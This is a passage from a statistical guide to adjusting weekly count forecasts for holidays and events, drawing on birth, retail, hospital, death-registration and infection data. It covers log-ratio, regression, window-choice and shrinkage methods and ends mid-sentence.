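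Festivals can also raise and lower the same count within a few weeks. *Beyond Sunny Skies* (2026) reports that traffic in the Chinese city of Xi'an peaks before Spring Festival (Lunar New Year), reaches its minimum during the holiday and rebounds afterwards. Lunar New Year's Day fell in ISO week 5 of 2025, but *Unequal urban capacities for mobility adaptation under fuel-price shocks* (2026) drops weeks 4 to 7 from its data on Chinese cities because of the festival. If a forecaster marked only week 5, the rush before the holiday and the return after it would stay in the baseline, and the forecast would put both in the wrong weeks the next year.

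### Births and shopping that move to other days

Holidays change the number of births that hospitals can schedule far more than the number they can't. Martin, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2018), in *Timing of singleton births by onset of labour and mode of birth*, analysed 5.1 million single births in English hospitals from 2005 to 2014. They compared each type of day with the average day, after allowing for the time of year and the long-term trend. Planned caesareans were at 153% of the daily average on ordinary Mondays, 9% on public holidays other than Christmas, and 162% on the first weekday after a holiday. Births that began and ended without intervention were at 98% of the average on holidays.

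The next table uses these estimates to compare full-term births in a week with a Monday holiday to those in an ordinary week.

| Kind of birth | Holiday Monday | Tuesday after | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous labour and birth | −2% | −2% | −0.6% |
| Induced labour, spontaneous birth | +1% | −15% | −2.0% |
| Planned caesarean | −94% | +17% | −17% |
| All term births | −15% | −2% | −2.4% |

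A 15% fall on the holiday becomes 2.4% over the week, mainly because one day is only about a seventh of the week. Suppose a count falls by a share d on one day and a share r of the lost activity comes back on other days of the same week. The weekly total then changes by about

−d × (1 − r) ÷ 7

A shop that closes for a day loses all of that day's sales. If 80% of its customers come on another day that week, the weekly total falls by only 2.9%, and if all of them do, it does not fall. Applying a daily effect to a weekly baseline can therefore cause a larger error than ignoring the holiday. For all term births, taking the 15% daily drop off the whole week would leave the forecast about 13% too low, while making no adjustment would leave it 2.5% too high.

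The estimated 17% weekly fall in planned caesareans is probably too large. Doctors still have to deliver those babies, but the busier Tuesday makes up for only a sixth of the missing operations, and a busier Friday before the holiday for another twentieth. Most of the rest must take place on other days in that week or the weeks around it. The model has no separate marker for those days, so it averages the extra operations in with ordinary weekdays.

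Shoppers also change which day they buy. McElroy, Monsell and Hutchinson (2018), in *Modeling of Holiday Effects and Seasonality in Daily Time Series*, studied daily card payments in nine kinds of US shop from October 2012 to April 2016 for the Census Bureau. Their model separates holiday effects from the trend and the weekly and yearly patterns. They report t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. These show an effect's direction and the strength of the evidence for it, but not its size in per cent. Black Friday is the day after Thanksgiving, and Cyber Monday is the Monday after it. A dash means that the researchers found no significant effect.

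| Kind of shop | Easter Sunday | Labor Day | Black Friday | Cyber Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | −10.8 | +2.9 | +39.8 | – |
| Sporting goods | −5.5 | – | +34.2 | +3.3 |
| Family clothing | −6.9 | −1.7 | +20.0 | – |
| Department stores | −2.1 | – | +15.5 | – |
| Electronics | −3.5 | −7.1 | +8.5 | +3.3 |
| Supermarkets | – | +2.4 | −3.0 | – |
| Home centres | −1.9 | −10.6 | – | +2.9 |
| Warehouse clubs | −2.2 | −5.4 | – | +2.4 |
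| Online and mail order | – | −9.3 | −5.0 | +5.7 |

The same holiday raises sales in some shops and lowers them in others. McElroy and colleagues suggest that supermarkets sell less on Black Friday because people have already bought food for Thanksgiving dinner. Most of those purchases happen in the same week, so the weekly total may barely change. Online shops lose sales on Black Friday and gain them on Cyber Monday. If weeks run from Monday to Sunday, these two days fall in different weeks, so a weekly series would show a dip and then a rise.

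Super Bowl Sunday, the day of the American football final, had a significant effect only on sporting goods shops, where the effect was weak and negative (−1.7). There was no significant effect on supermarkets, perhaps because people buy the food in the days before. The model has no marker for the days before the Super Bowl or Thanksgiving, so both explanations about food shopping are guesses.

### Visits to hospitals and clinics

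Holidays raise arrivals at some emergency departments and lower them at others. *Impact of Weather and Holidays on Orthopedic Emergency Room Crowding* reports that one European trauma centre saw 57.7 orthopaedic patients on an average working day, 54.7 on a weekend day and 48.1 on a public holiday. *Enhancing the forecast accuracy of the daily number of patients arrivals* reports that arrivals at an Iranian hospital rise on holidays and on the day after. Forecasters should therefore check an effect from another country's hospitals against local data before using it.

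At the trauma centre, a holiday on a working day removes about 10 patients from a week of roughly 398, or 2.4%. Under the Poisson model, a count of that size has a standard deviation of about 20 patients. The 17% daily effect is well established across many holidays, but it is too small to see in a single week's total.

A quiet day and a busy day can fall close together around a holiday. *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* reports that a Romanian emergency department's lowest daily count between January 2025 and April 2026 was 167 visits, on 31 December 2025, and its highest was 340, on 2 January 2025. These dates belong to different New Years, so the counts do not prove that patients put off their visits. If the same pattern occurs every year, the low and high counts partly cancel in the weekly total whenever both days fall in the same week.

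An apparent holiday effect can also be an ordinary weekday effect. *Incidence of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest on a Postholiday Weekday* compares the first weekday after time off with other weekdays. Cardiac arrests were 10% more frequent after both two days off and four or more. After a single day off they were 3% more frequent, with a confidence interval from 2% fewer to 8% more. The increase did not grow beyond two days off, although the researchers interpret it as growing with the length of the break. Most two-day breaks are ordinary weekends, and weekends alone gave a 9% increase, so this is largely a Monday effect. Every week has one first day back at work, so when Monday is a holiday, the extra cases move to Tuesday and the weekly total hardly changes.

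School holidays have a clearer effect on infections, but the effect is delayed. *Effect of Winter School Breaks on Influenza-like Illness, Argentina, 2005–2008* found that children aged 5 to 14 made 17% fewer visits for flu-like illness than expected in the first week of the winter break and 33% fewer in the first week after it. The fall was largest after the break, probably because the infections it prevented would have led to visits a week or so later. An adjustment that ends with the holiday would miss the largest part of the effect.

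### Closed offices and late reports

Weekly death figures for England and Wales count deaths by registration date, and register offices close on public holidays. The next table uses weekly releases from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), beginning with *Deaths registered weekly in England and Wales, provisional* (2024). The last column compares each week with the average of the two February weeks, about 12,600 deaths.

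| Week ending | Weekdays closed | Deaths registered | Compared with February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2023 | 2 | 7,447 | −41% |
| 5 January 2024 | 1 | 11,947 | −5% |
| 12 January 2024 | 0 | 13,710 | +9% |
| 2 February 2024 | 0 | 12,662 | |
| 9 February 2024 | 0 | 12,527 | |

Office closures account for almost all of the Christmas dip. In February the offices registered about 2,520 deaths per working day, so three working days would give 7,560, close to the 7,447 in the table. In New Year week, four working days at that pace would have given about 10,100, but the offices registered 11,947 because they were also registering deaths left over from Christmas. The next week was a full working week, and the count rose above February's level.

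ONS (2022) warns that registrations are often high in the first two weeks of January because offices are clearing the backlog from the holiday closures. In 2024 only the second of those weeks was high, because the offices closed again for New Year's Day. The three holiday weeks together still had about 4,700 fewer registrations than three February weeks, so the offices were probably clearing the backlog until late January. Some of the shortfall could also be due to fewer deaths.

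Easter causes a similar delay. ONS reported that only 30% of the deaths registered in the week ending 5 April 2024, which contained Easter Monday, had occurred in the previous seven days, compared with 45% in its release for early February. The median delay between death and registration rose from seven days to nine. Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, told the Science Media Centre that this is arguably the worst time of year for short-term trends in registrations, partly because it has two public holidays.

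A forecaster can predict much of this effect by counting closed days in the target week and the week used for comparison. ONS weeks end on Friday. The last full week of 2025 ended on 26 December and lost both Christmas Day and Boxing Day (ONS, 2026). In 2026, Christmas Day is a Friday and Boxing Day a Saturday, so the second public holiday moves to Monday 28 December. The week ending 25 December 2026 has four working days, compared with three in the 2025 week. A forecast that repeats the 2025 count would be about 25% too low, and the forecast for the following week would probably be too high.

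Late reports affected COVID-19 counts in the same way. Confirmed US cases dipped around Thanksgiving and New Year because health departments closed, according to *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*. The share of outpatient visits involving COVID-like illness rose at the same holidays because people postponed routine appointments, which reduced total visits. A forecaster who applied the holiday effect from one series to the other would adjust in the wrong direction.

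Real changes and reporting changes can also overlap. Reported COVID-19 cases in Pennsylvania were 1.3 to 1.41 times higher six to eight days after a holiday between March 2020 and January 2021, according to *Modeling post-holiday surge in COVID-19 cases in Pennsylvania counties*. The researchers note that symptoms take four to five days to appear and test results up to three more, so the timing fits infections at holiday gatherings. A backlog of reports from the holiday could also contribute to the rise.

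In Lyon, France, influenza cases outside hospitals fell in the second week of the 2023–24 Christmas holidays, as did the number of tests. Hospital cases did not fall, and the share of positive tests outside hospitals stayed the same. *Community and Hospital‐Based Laboratory Surveillance for Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and SARS‐CoV‐2* does not establish whether fewer people were ill or fewer took a test. Forecasters of illness need to know which it was to decide whether to correct the count, but the distinction doesn't matter for forecasting laboratory workload.

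### Which effects stay the same from year to year

The effects of closures are the easiest to carry forward, since the calendar fixes the number of working days in advance, but they can change when the recording system does. In autumn 2020 the Flemish school health network captured about 60% of children's positive COVID-19 tests in term time and only a quarter in the first holidays. After laboratories began sending it results automatically in January 2021, the network captured nearly all of them, according to *COVID-19 surveillance in the Flemish school system*. A holiday correction based on the autumn data would have made later forecasts worse.

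For decades, fewer babies have been born on holidays than on other days in several countries, but the size of the difference has changed. Japanese hospitals in 1998 averaged 1,957 births a day on weekdays and 1,433 on weekends and national holidays, 27% fewer, according to *Nationwide Description of Live Japanese Births by Day of the Week*. Sassa, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Holiday effect on childbirth*, analysed 21.9 million Japanese births from 1979 to 2018 and found that the gap between holidays and other days had widened. They suggest that doctors move high-risk births to one or two days before a holiday.

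According to *Identity Selection and the Social Construction of Birthdays*, parents in the United States once preferred major holidays as their children's birthdays, but by about 2000 there was a strong bias against Christmas Day. An average over 20 years would have been a poor guide to holiday births in either period.

The card data on shops cover too few years to show whether the effects are stable. They contain only three Labor Days, four Black Fridays and four Easters, and many of the series dip in spring 2013 because the collection of merchants' data was weak then. The effects on Black Friday sales are so large relative to their standard errors that their direction is hardly in doubt. Effects with t-statistics near 2, such as Easter's at department stores, could easily look different in another four years.

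Pooling different holidays can hide their effects. *Exploring Calendar Effects for Influenza*, by Simpson, Venkat and colleagues, found no significant effect on laboratory-confirmed cases in Milwaukee from 2004 to 2009 when holidays were grouped together, but it did find effects for separate holidays in some age groups. For example, cases among people aged 5 to 24 were lower in Super Bowl week and higher in the weeks before and after. Because the study covered many holidays and several age groups with small counts, some of these results are probably due to chance.

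### Separating the holiday from the season

Christmas falls at the same time every year, so more years of data from one country do not help to separate its effect from the season's. In *Revisiting the “Christmas Holiday Effect” in the Southern Hemisphere*, Knight, Schilling and colleagues (2016) set out to check an earlier study's finding that deaths from natural causes in the United States are nearly 5% higher than expected around Christmas and New Year. Cold and influenza also raise American deaths at that time. A smooth seasonal curve can remove a gradual winter rise, but not the effect of a short cold spell or flu peak that tends to come in late December.

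Knight and colleagues studied New Zealand, where Christmas is in summer, to separate the effect of the holiday from that of winter. They fitted a smooth curve to 738,409 deaths from 1988 to 2013 and compared it with the actual count for 25 December to 7 January. Cardiac deaths outside hospital were 4.2% above the curve (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 7.7%). Cardiac deaths in hospital and total deaths did not differ significantly from the curve. The effect was similar in four successive parts of the period, although it was so small that the test could have missed a real change.

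The New Zealand result modestly supports a Christmas effect without cold weather. It is the only one of six comparisons with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and it disappears if the two-week window starts two days earlier or four days later. Even if it is real, it amounts to about four extra deaths a year, or 0.4% of all deaths in those two weeks. In the English and Welsh series, closed register offices change the Christmas count by 41%. A forecaster of weekly registrations therefore needs to account for office closures but can ignore an effect as small as New Zealand's.

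Studies from other countries do not settle the question. *Excess mortality at Christmas due to cardiovascular disease in the HUNT study* reports that deaths in Norway rise from 22 December and peak from 25 to 27 December, mostly because of cardiovascular disease. However, Christmas is cold in Norway. *Weather Trumps Festivity?* reports that hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease in Queensland, Australia, peak in August, during the southern winter. This shows that winter matters more than Christmas over a whole year, but Christmas could still raise admissions by a few per cent for two weeks.

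In Milwaukee, laboratories confirmed an average of 0.52 influenza A cases a week in school holidays and 2.49 in term, according to *Incorporating calendar effects to predict influenza seasonality in Milwaukee, Wisconsin*. This difference of nearly 80% can't all be attributed to holidays, because high counts usually came between the winter and spring breaks, when schools were open. *Effect of planned school breaks on student absenteeism due to influenza‐like illness* (He, Norton and colleagues, 2024) adds a control for this by treating nine days between the winter and spring breaks as a "pseudo-break", which shows how much absences change over a similar period without a holiday.

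The effects of moving holidays are easier to separate from seasonal effects because these holidays fall in different seasons over the years. Ramadan, the Islamic month of fasting from dawn to sunset, and Eid al-Fitr, which ends it, move through the seasons, so the length of the daily fast varies by year and place. *Religiosity and Terrorism* uses this variation to compare districts and years within predominantly Muslim countries, and finds fewer terrorist events where fasting was more intense. It measures events in the year after Ramadan, so it does not show whether counts change during the fast itself.

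Reese, Ruby and Pape (2017), in *Days of Action or Restraint?*, found less violence on important Islamic holidays with public days off, contrary to the common belief that the Islamic calendar mainly increases violence. They argue that militants hold back because they expect the public to disapprove. The weekly total may not fall, however, since militants could postpone attacks by a few days. Newsrooms may also have fewer staff on holidays, in which case datasets built from news reports would miss some attacks.

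Even when a holiday moves through the year, forecasters need a long series to separate its effect from the season's. Five successive Eids span only about 44 days of the solar year, so five years of weekly counts may include the festival only in late winter and spring.

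## Estimating an event effect from a few years of data

In the formula that joins a baseline to an event, the forecaster has to supply only the event effect E, on the log scale. An annual event gives one observation a year, and few organisations have more than five or six usable years. The error in an estimate from so little data can be larger than the effect itself, so the forecaster has to decide both how to calculate the estimate and how much of it to use.

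### The log ratio by hand

Each past year gives one log ratio, which is the logarithm of the event week's actual count divided by an estimate of what that count would have been without the event. The estimate of E is the average of these log ratios.

Suppose a bakery has three years of sales data covering a festival that falls in a different week each spring. The forecaster estimates the expected count by averaging the two weeks before the festival and the two weeks after it, leaving out any week that the festival also affects.

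| Year | Expected without the festival | Actual | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,041 | 1.041 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1,050 | 1,160 | 1.105 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,291 | 1.174 | 0.16 |

The mean is 0.10, and exp(0.10) is 1.105, so the estimated effect of the festival is a rise in sales of about 10.5%. When logarithms are averaged, a rise and the fall that would reverse it cancel out. For example, a 25% rise in one year and a 20% fall in another average to zero on the log scale, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

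Taking weeks from both sides of the event cancels steady growth, but the expected count is still noisy. With four neighbouring weeks and independent noise of 4% a week, the log ratio has noise of 4% × √(1 + 1/4), or about 4.5%. The method fails when the seasonal level changes at the event. Late December falls between a busy early December and a quiet January, and their average need not be close to the count for a late December without Christmas.

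In *Time Series Treatment Effects Analysis with Always-Missing Controls*, Walmart researchers Shu, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to daily sales in six departments. They divided each year's estimated holiday effect by that year's sales level, averaged the ratios for 2012 to 2014, and multiplied the average by the 2015 level. To estimate sales without the holiday, they used the fitted values of a neural network trained on the whole series, assuming it would reproduce the ordinary pattern and miss the rare spikes. Their forecasts for Thanksgiving and Christmas 2015 had errors of 4% to 13%, depending on the department. When they instead extrapolated from the data before each holiday, the errors were 9% to 253%. This suggests using data from both sides of the holiday to estimate the expected count. The study is weaker evidence on whether to adjust at all, because they tested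 only one year and did not try repeating the previous year's holiday sales as a forecast.

### The same estimate by regression

A regression estimates the trend, the season and the event effect together:

log(expected count) = a + b × week number + seasonal waves + β × x

Here x is a calendar regressor, equal to 1 in festival weeks and 0 in all others, and β is the event effect on the log scale. The actual count follows a Poisson or negative binomial distribution around the expected count. Every ordinary week helps to estimate the trend and the seasonal pattern. The model can include a separate regressor for each holiday.

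The regression gives almost the same answer as the hand method. If the trend and season were known exactly, the Poisson estimate of exp(β) would be total sales in the festival weeks divided by total expected sales in those weeks. For the bakery that is 3,492 ÷ 3,150, which gives β = 0.103. This differs slightly from 0.10 because the Poisson model gives busier years more weight.

The standard errors can differ much more. The Poisson model gives β a standard error of 1 ÷ √3,492, or 1.7%, because it allows only for Poisson noise. The scatter of the bakery's three log ratios implies 3.5%. A negative binomial model estimates the extra variation from the ordinary weeks, which brings its standard error closer to 3.5%. But a single β for all years assumes that the festival has the same effect every time. *Holidays and Events*, the documentation for LinkedIn's Greykite forecasting library, states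 this assumption. If the effect varies from year to year, the reported standard error is still too small.

Counts in neighbouring weeks also tend to be high or low together, for instance during a flu wave or a spell of bad weather. A model that treats the weeks as independent will usually misstate how certain it is. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, uses a negative binomial model in which part of each week's departure from the long-run level carries over to the next:

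departure this week = φ × departure last week + new noise

The calendar regressors are added to the rest of the model. The carry-over also improves the estimate of the event effect, because the weeks on either side show whether the count was already running high. If departures have a standard deviation of 5% and φ is 0.7, knowing both neighbouring weeks reduces the uncertainty about the festival week to about 2.9%. The hand method gets a similar benefit by using nearby weeks.

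The regression can also fail to separate the event's effect from the season's. This hardly matters for a fixed-date holiday such as Christmas, because the forecast needs only the sum of the two effects. For this reason, the US Census Bureau's program for adjusting monthly series includes the effect of Christmas Day in the seasonal component, as Roberts, Holan and Monsell explain in *Comparison of X-12-ARIMA Trading Day and Holiday Regressors with Country Specific Regressors*. For moving holidays, however, the Bureau's *Modeling and Model Selection for Moving Holidays* warns that models without a separate holiday term often forecast less well.

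To separate a moving holiday's effect from the seasonal pattern, the Bureau subtracts the holiday regressor's long-run average, which the seasonal pattern already includes. Suppose Easter affects sales evenly over the eight days before Easter Sunday. The March regressor starts as the share of those days that fall in March, which averages 0.353 over 400 years of Easters. In 2026 four of the eight days fell in March, so the regressor is 0.5 − 0.353 = 0.147. In 2025 none did, so it is −0.353. If Easter adds 3% to sales in a month that contains all eight days, March 2026 sales should be 1.5% higher relative to the seasonal pattern than March 2025 sales.

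### Choosing the holiday window

The holiday window is the set of days or weeks that the regressor marks. For weekly counts, the regressor can be the share of the window's days that fall in each week. If weeks begin on Monday, two of the eight days before Easter always fall in the week before Easter week and six in Easter week. The split varies for Christmas, with three of the eight days before it falling in Christmas week in 2025 and four in 2026. If the run-up to Christmas adds sales worth 40% of a normal week, spread evenly over the eight days, Christmas week gains 15% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. A regressor that only marked Christmas week would have the same value in both years.

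The Census Bureau's program tries Easter windows of 1, 8 and 15 days, as well as no Easter effect, and chooses among them by a score called AICC:

AICC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2p ÷ (1 − (p + 1)/N)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits, p is the number of coefficients and N is the number of observations. A lower score is better, so a regressor has to improve the fit by enough to offset the penalty for its coefficient. Roberts and colleagues treat differences below 1 as inconclusive and require the same outliers in both models. They also compare forecasts of months that were not used to fit the models.

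A window can have the right length but the wrong shape. In many countries, shoppers buy more before Good Friday, but shops sell less from Good Friday to Easter Monday, which is a public holiday. Findley, Wills and Monsell tested this on Australian retail sales in *Issues in Estimating Easter Regressors Using RegARIMA Models with X-12-ARIMA*.

| Easter regressor | AICC |
|---|---|
| None | 2,651.4 |
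| 1 day before Easter | 2,653.5 |
| 8 days before Easter | 2,639.1 |
| 15 days before Easter | 2,639.4 |
| 6 days before Good Friday, plus a separate effect from Good Friday to Easter Monday | 2,625.0 |

The 8-day and 15-day windows fit too similarly to choose between them. Two effects with opposite signs, one for the rise and one for the fall, fit far better than either window. A single window covering both would have averaged them into a small effect that was wrong on every day.

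Findley and colleagues also measured how often the program detects an Easter effect. They built 30 artificial monthly series with known effects of 1%, 3% or 8% and gave the program between 4 and 12 years of each. With four years, it detected every 3% and 8% effect but missed 89 of the 90 effects of 1%. It missed 15 of those 90 with eight years and one with twelve. Forecasters will probably get worse results, because the artificial effects were the same every year. When the model also had to estimate a difference between weekdays and weekends, the program missed 19 of 30 effects of 3% with four years of data.

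The program was less reliable at choosing the length of the window. With six years of data, it chose a shorter window for 18 of the 30 series that had a 15-day effect of 3%. With twelve years, it chose 15 days for 14 of the 30 series with an 8-day effect, and these errors disappeared when the researchers marked a single unusual March as an outlier. Choosing the wrong length did little harm. With twelve years of data, treating an 8-day effect of 3% as a 15-day one left a typical error of 0.55% in the March and April figures, compared with 1.5% when the model had no Easter effect.

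One or two unusual months can also produce a false effect. The program found no Easter effects in the original artificial series, but after the researchers disturbed two spring months by 4% each, it found false effects in 23 of the 30 series. This probably happens in real data too. Wills, in *Issues in Identifying Easter Effects in Economic Time Series*, found that the program chose an Easter effect for 24 of 87 US manufacturing series. One effect disappeared under a better model, and five of the other 23 disappeared once she marked a single unusual March or April. A simple check is to recalculate the estimate with each year left out in turn. The bakery's 0.10 becomes 0.13 without the first year and 0.07 without the third, so no single year accounts for the whole effect.

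Each extra week in a window adds another coefficient, with its own error, to estimate from the same few years. A smooth curve needs fewer coefficients. *tis the season to be bayesian* (2020) describes how the clothing retailer Stitch Fix models each holiday's effect as a function of the number of days to or from it. The curve is a skewed bell that can rise slowly before a holiday and drop quickly after it. Four numbers set its height, position, width and skew, however many days it covers. A forecaster of weekly counts can add up the curve over the seven days of each week. The curve has only one hump, so it could not describe the Australian Easter effect.

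### Two holidays in the same week

If two holidays fall in the same week, the simplest rule is to add their effects on the log scale. A festival that raises sales by 20% and a school holiday that raises them by 10% would together raise them by 32%. Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool from Facebook, adds the effects of overlapping events. In an example from Facebook's *Modeling Holidays*, a playoff game adds 1.22 to a daily series about an American football player, and a Super Bowl, which is also a playoff game, adds another 1.20.

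Google's BigQuery, a data warehouse with a built-in forecasting model, uses a different rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, argue that most holiday effects come from having time off, and people cannot take the same day off twice. When holidays overlap, their model therefore uses only the largest positive effect and the largest negative one. Under this rule, the festival and school holiday together would raise sales by 20%. The rule is plausible for leisure travel but less so for food, since families celebrating two festivals may well cook for both.

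Neither rule comes with evidence from actual overlaps, and few series contain enough overlaps to provide any. JDemetra+'s *Handling of specific holidays*, the documentation for a program that many European statistical offices use, ignores overlaps in its long-run averages on the grounds that they are rare and usually unimportant. When holidays overlap every year, the data show only their combined effect. This often happens with Christmas and New Year, whose windows can share a week. The forecast is fine as long as the forecaster treats them as one event.

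### What k years can tell

The log ratio for a single year differs from the average effect E for two reasons. The count and its expected value are noisy, with standard deviation σ, and the effect itself varies from year to year, with standard deviation τ. If the two are independent, one year's log ratio has variance τ² + σ², and the average over k years has variance

V = (τ² + σ²) ÷ k

Now compare two forecasts of next year's event week. One ignores the event, and its expected squared error includes E². The other uses the estimated effect, and its expected squared error includes V instead. Everything else, including next year's own noise, is the same for both. Using the estimate therefore reduces the expected squared error only if

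E² > V

The square root of V is the break-even effect, the smallest effect worth estimating from k years:

| Noise σ | Variation between years τ | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 3% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

The last row roughly matches the clinic with 100 patients a week, where Poisson noise alone is 10%. With three years of data, adjusting that clinic's forecast for a festival that raises attendance by 5% is not worthwhile, even though the effect is real. Statistics New Zealand had the same problem with national data. *Easter Effects* (Créquer and Clendon, 2011) describes calendar effects as easy to model but hard to estimate, because the country's series are so volatile.

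The bakery's three log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.06, so their mean has a standard error of 0.06 ÷ √3, or 0.035. With three observations, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.05 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not significant at the 5% level.

That test checks whether an effect of zero can be ruled out, but a forecaster only needs the smaller expected error. E is unknown, but the square of the estimate is on average E² + V, so subtracting V gives a fair estimate of E². The estimate is therefore worth using when its square exceeds 2V, that is, when it is at least 1.41 standard errors from zero. The bakery's estimate is 2.9 standard errors from zero. AICC leads to nearly the same threshold in long series, since each added coefficient must raise twice the log-likelihood by about 2. In the artificial Easter series, the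 program's standard procedure added a 5% significance test after the AICC comparison. With six years of data, the added test raised the number of missed 1% effects from 22 to 28 out of 90.

Three years are also too few to estimate V reliably. If three observations have a standard deviation of 0.06, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.38. The ordinary weeks give a better estimate of σ because there are many more of them. The forecaster can calculate a log ratio for each ordinary week, as for the festival, and take the standard deviation of those ratios. If it is 5%, the bakery's noise variance is 0.0025. Subtracting that from the observed 0.0036 leaves 0.0011 for real differences between years, so τ is about 3%.

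### How much of the estimate to use

The forecaster can also use part of the estimate. If a is the adjustment on the log scale and E is the effect missing from the baseline, the adjustment changes the squared error from E² to (E − a)². The gain is

E² − (E − a)² = a × (2E − a)

An adjustment reduces the squared or absolute error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If the true effect is 5%, any upward adjustment of less than about 10% helps, and one of 12% is worse than none. If the comparator week already contains the same festival at the same strength, the missing effect is zero and any adjustment increases the expected error.

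Adjusting by too little is fairly safe. An adjustment of half the true effect E gives a gain of 0.5E × 1.5E, which is three quarters of the largest possible gain. An adjustment of one and a half times the true effect gives the same gain, but one of more than twice the true effect gives a loss.

The rule also explains why an adjustment can help most of the time without reducing the average squared error. When the true effect E is at the break-even point, a normally distributed estimate falls between zero and 2E, where the adjustment helps, about 68% of the time. In the other 32%, the losses are large enough to cancel the gains. A forecaster who only counts how often the adjustment helps would think it was working.

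Pulling an estimate part of the way towards zero is called shrinkage. Suppose the forecaster believes, before seeing the data, that effects of this kind are centred on zero with standard deviation ω. This belief is called a prior. If the forecaster uses a share w of the estimate, the average squared error in the effect is

(1 − w)² × ω² + w² × V

The first term is the cost of pulling back a real effect, and the second is the cost of keeping noise. The derivative with respect to w is −2(1 − w)ω² + 2wV, and setting it to zero gives the best share:

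w = ω² ÷ (ω² + V)

For the bakery, V is 0.0012. The table shows the result for two priors and the typical error in the effect for each choice, where the error is averaged over the effects that the prior allows.

| Prior standard deviation ω | Share kept | Adjustment | Error if ignored | Error with the full estimate | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89% | 0.089 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
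| 0.03 | 43% | 0.043 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

If effects of 10% are common (the wide prior), shrinkage changes the estimate little. If most festivals move sales by 3% or less (the narrow prior), an estimate of 10% from three years is probably partly luck. In that case, using the full estimate is worse on average than ignoring the festival, and using 43% of it is better than either. For a bakery that expects 1,150 sales next year without the festival, the forecast is 1,271 with the full estimate, 1,257 with the wide prior and 1,200 with the narrow prior.

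The prior therefore matters, and it has to come from outside the three years in question. Published effects for similar series are one source. Wills reports that the Easter coefficients the Census Bureau uses for 15 US retail series range from 0.011 to 0.094, with a median of 0.029. But the Bureau leaves the other 14 series she examined unadjusted, so these coefficients probably overstate the Easter effect for a typical kind of shop.

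### Borrowing from other holidays, shops and days

Forecasting software applies the same idea automatically. Prophet, which Taylor and Letham introduced in *Forecasting at Scale*, adds up a trend, seasonal terms and event effects. It fits the coefficients that are most probable given the data and the priors, as Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026) describe in *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*. According to the R Project's manual for the package, the prior on an added variable is normal and, by default, as wide as the prior on holidays. With a normal prior and roughly normal noise, the result is close to what the shrinkage formula gives when ω equals the width of the prior.

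Prophet's default width is 10, which leaves holiday effects almost unshrunk. When effects are proportions of the trend, a width of 10 makes it quite ordinary for a festival to multiply sales by eleven. Facebook recommends reducing the width if the holiday effects overfit by following the noise of particular years. A width of 0.10 or 0.03 would correspond to the rows of the bakery table. Prophet also attaches each holiday to a date, so in a weekly series the forecaster has to move the holiday to the date that represents its week, or the model will miss it.

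Shrinking towards zero wastes information if similar events usually have effects in the same direction. The R package bsts can instead shrink each holiday's effect towards the average of the others, as Scott documents in *Regression Based Holiday Models*. The model estimates the average and the spread from the data. If the bakery's other festivals average 0.06 with a spread of 0.03, the new estimate is 0.077, which is 43% of the way from 0.06 to 0.10. Scott's example has three holidays, and he notes that so few produce little shrinkage because the model cannot estimate how much holidays normally differ.

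A company with many shops or clinics can pool data across them instead. Chapados developed his model for stock planning, where many series have only 30 to 100 weekly or monthly observations. Each series has its own coefficients for promotions and special events, but the model draws them from a common distribution and estimates the centre of that distribution from all the series. The coefficients are proportional effects, so small and large shops can share a distribution.

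Pooling removes some kinds of error and leaves others. Suppose L shops share the same average festival effect and the same good and bad festival years, but have independent noise. The variance of the pooled estimate is

V = (τ² + σ²/L) ÷ k

With noise of 10%, variation between years (τ) of 3% and three years of data (k), the estimate for one shop has a standard error of 6.0%. Pooling a hundred shops reduces it to 1.8%. Pooling a thousand would hardly improve on that, because all the shops share the same three festivals and the error cannot fall below τ/√k, or 1.7%. Pooling helps most when individual counts are small and noisy. If shops differ, each shop's estimate should move only part of the way to the group average.

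In *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue*, Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2021) analysed two years of weekly revenue from a US grocery chain, covering 100 product categories in nine groups of stores. Pooling the response to discounts improved forecasts for about 45% of the category and store-group pairs, with the smaller store groups usually gaining most. Even with this many series, they judged two years too short to estimate holiday effects at all. One remedy they describe is to treat the holiday weeks as missing, so that a Christmas spike does not distort the estimated level and seasonal pattern. This helps protect forecasts for the ordinary weeks that follow, but it provides no forecast for the holidays themselves.

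To estimate a holiday's effect, BigQuery's model first removes every day affected by a holiday and fills the gaps by interpolation, accounting for the season. The difference between the actual and interpolated values is the raw effect. The model then treats each day of a long Thanksgiving week as its own small holiday and smooths that day's effect over the years. It can therefore capture a holiday that reduces shopping on Thursday and increases it on Friday.

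Splitting a holiday's effect into daily effects doesn't add years of data. With three Thanksgivings, each of the seven daily effects is estimated from three observations, and if daily noise is independent, the sum of the seven estimates has the same variance as a single estimate from the weekly totals. Splitting therefore doesn't improve a weekly forecast for Thanksgiving. It is useful for Christmas, because the forecaster can add up the daily effects according to which days fall in which week. When the data are already weekly, Cheng and colleagues widen the window to a week so that it contains exactly one data point each year, which leaves no separate daily effects to estimate.

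### Abnormal years

A single abnormal year can badly distort an average of three or four. Suppose the bakery adds 2020, when the authorities closed most shops in festival week and the log ratio was −0.50. The standard error rises from 0.035 to 0.15, and the mean of the four years becomes −0.05, so the festival appears to reduce sales.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, compare six ways of handling such interruptions:

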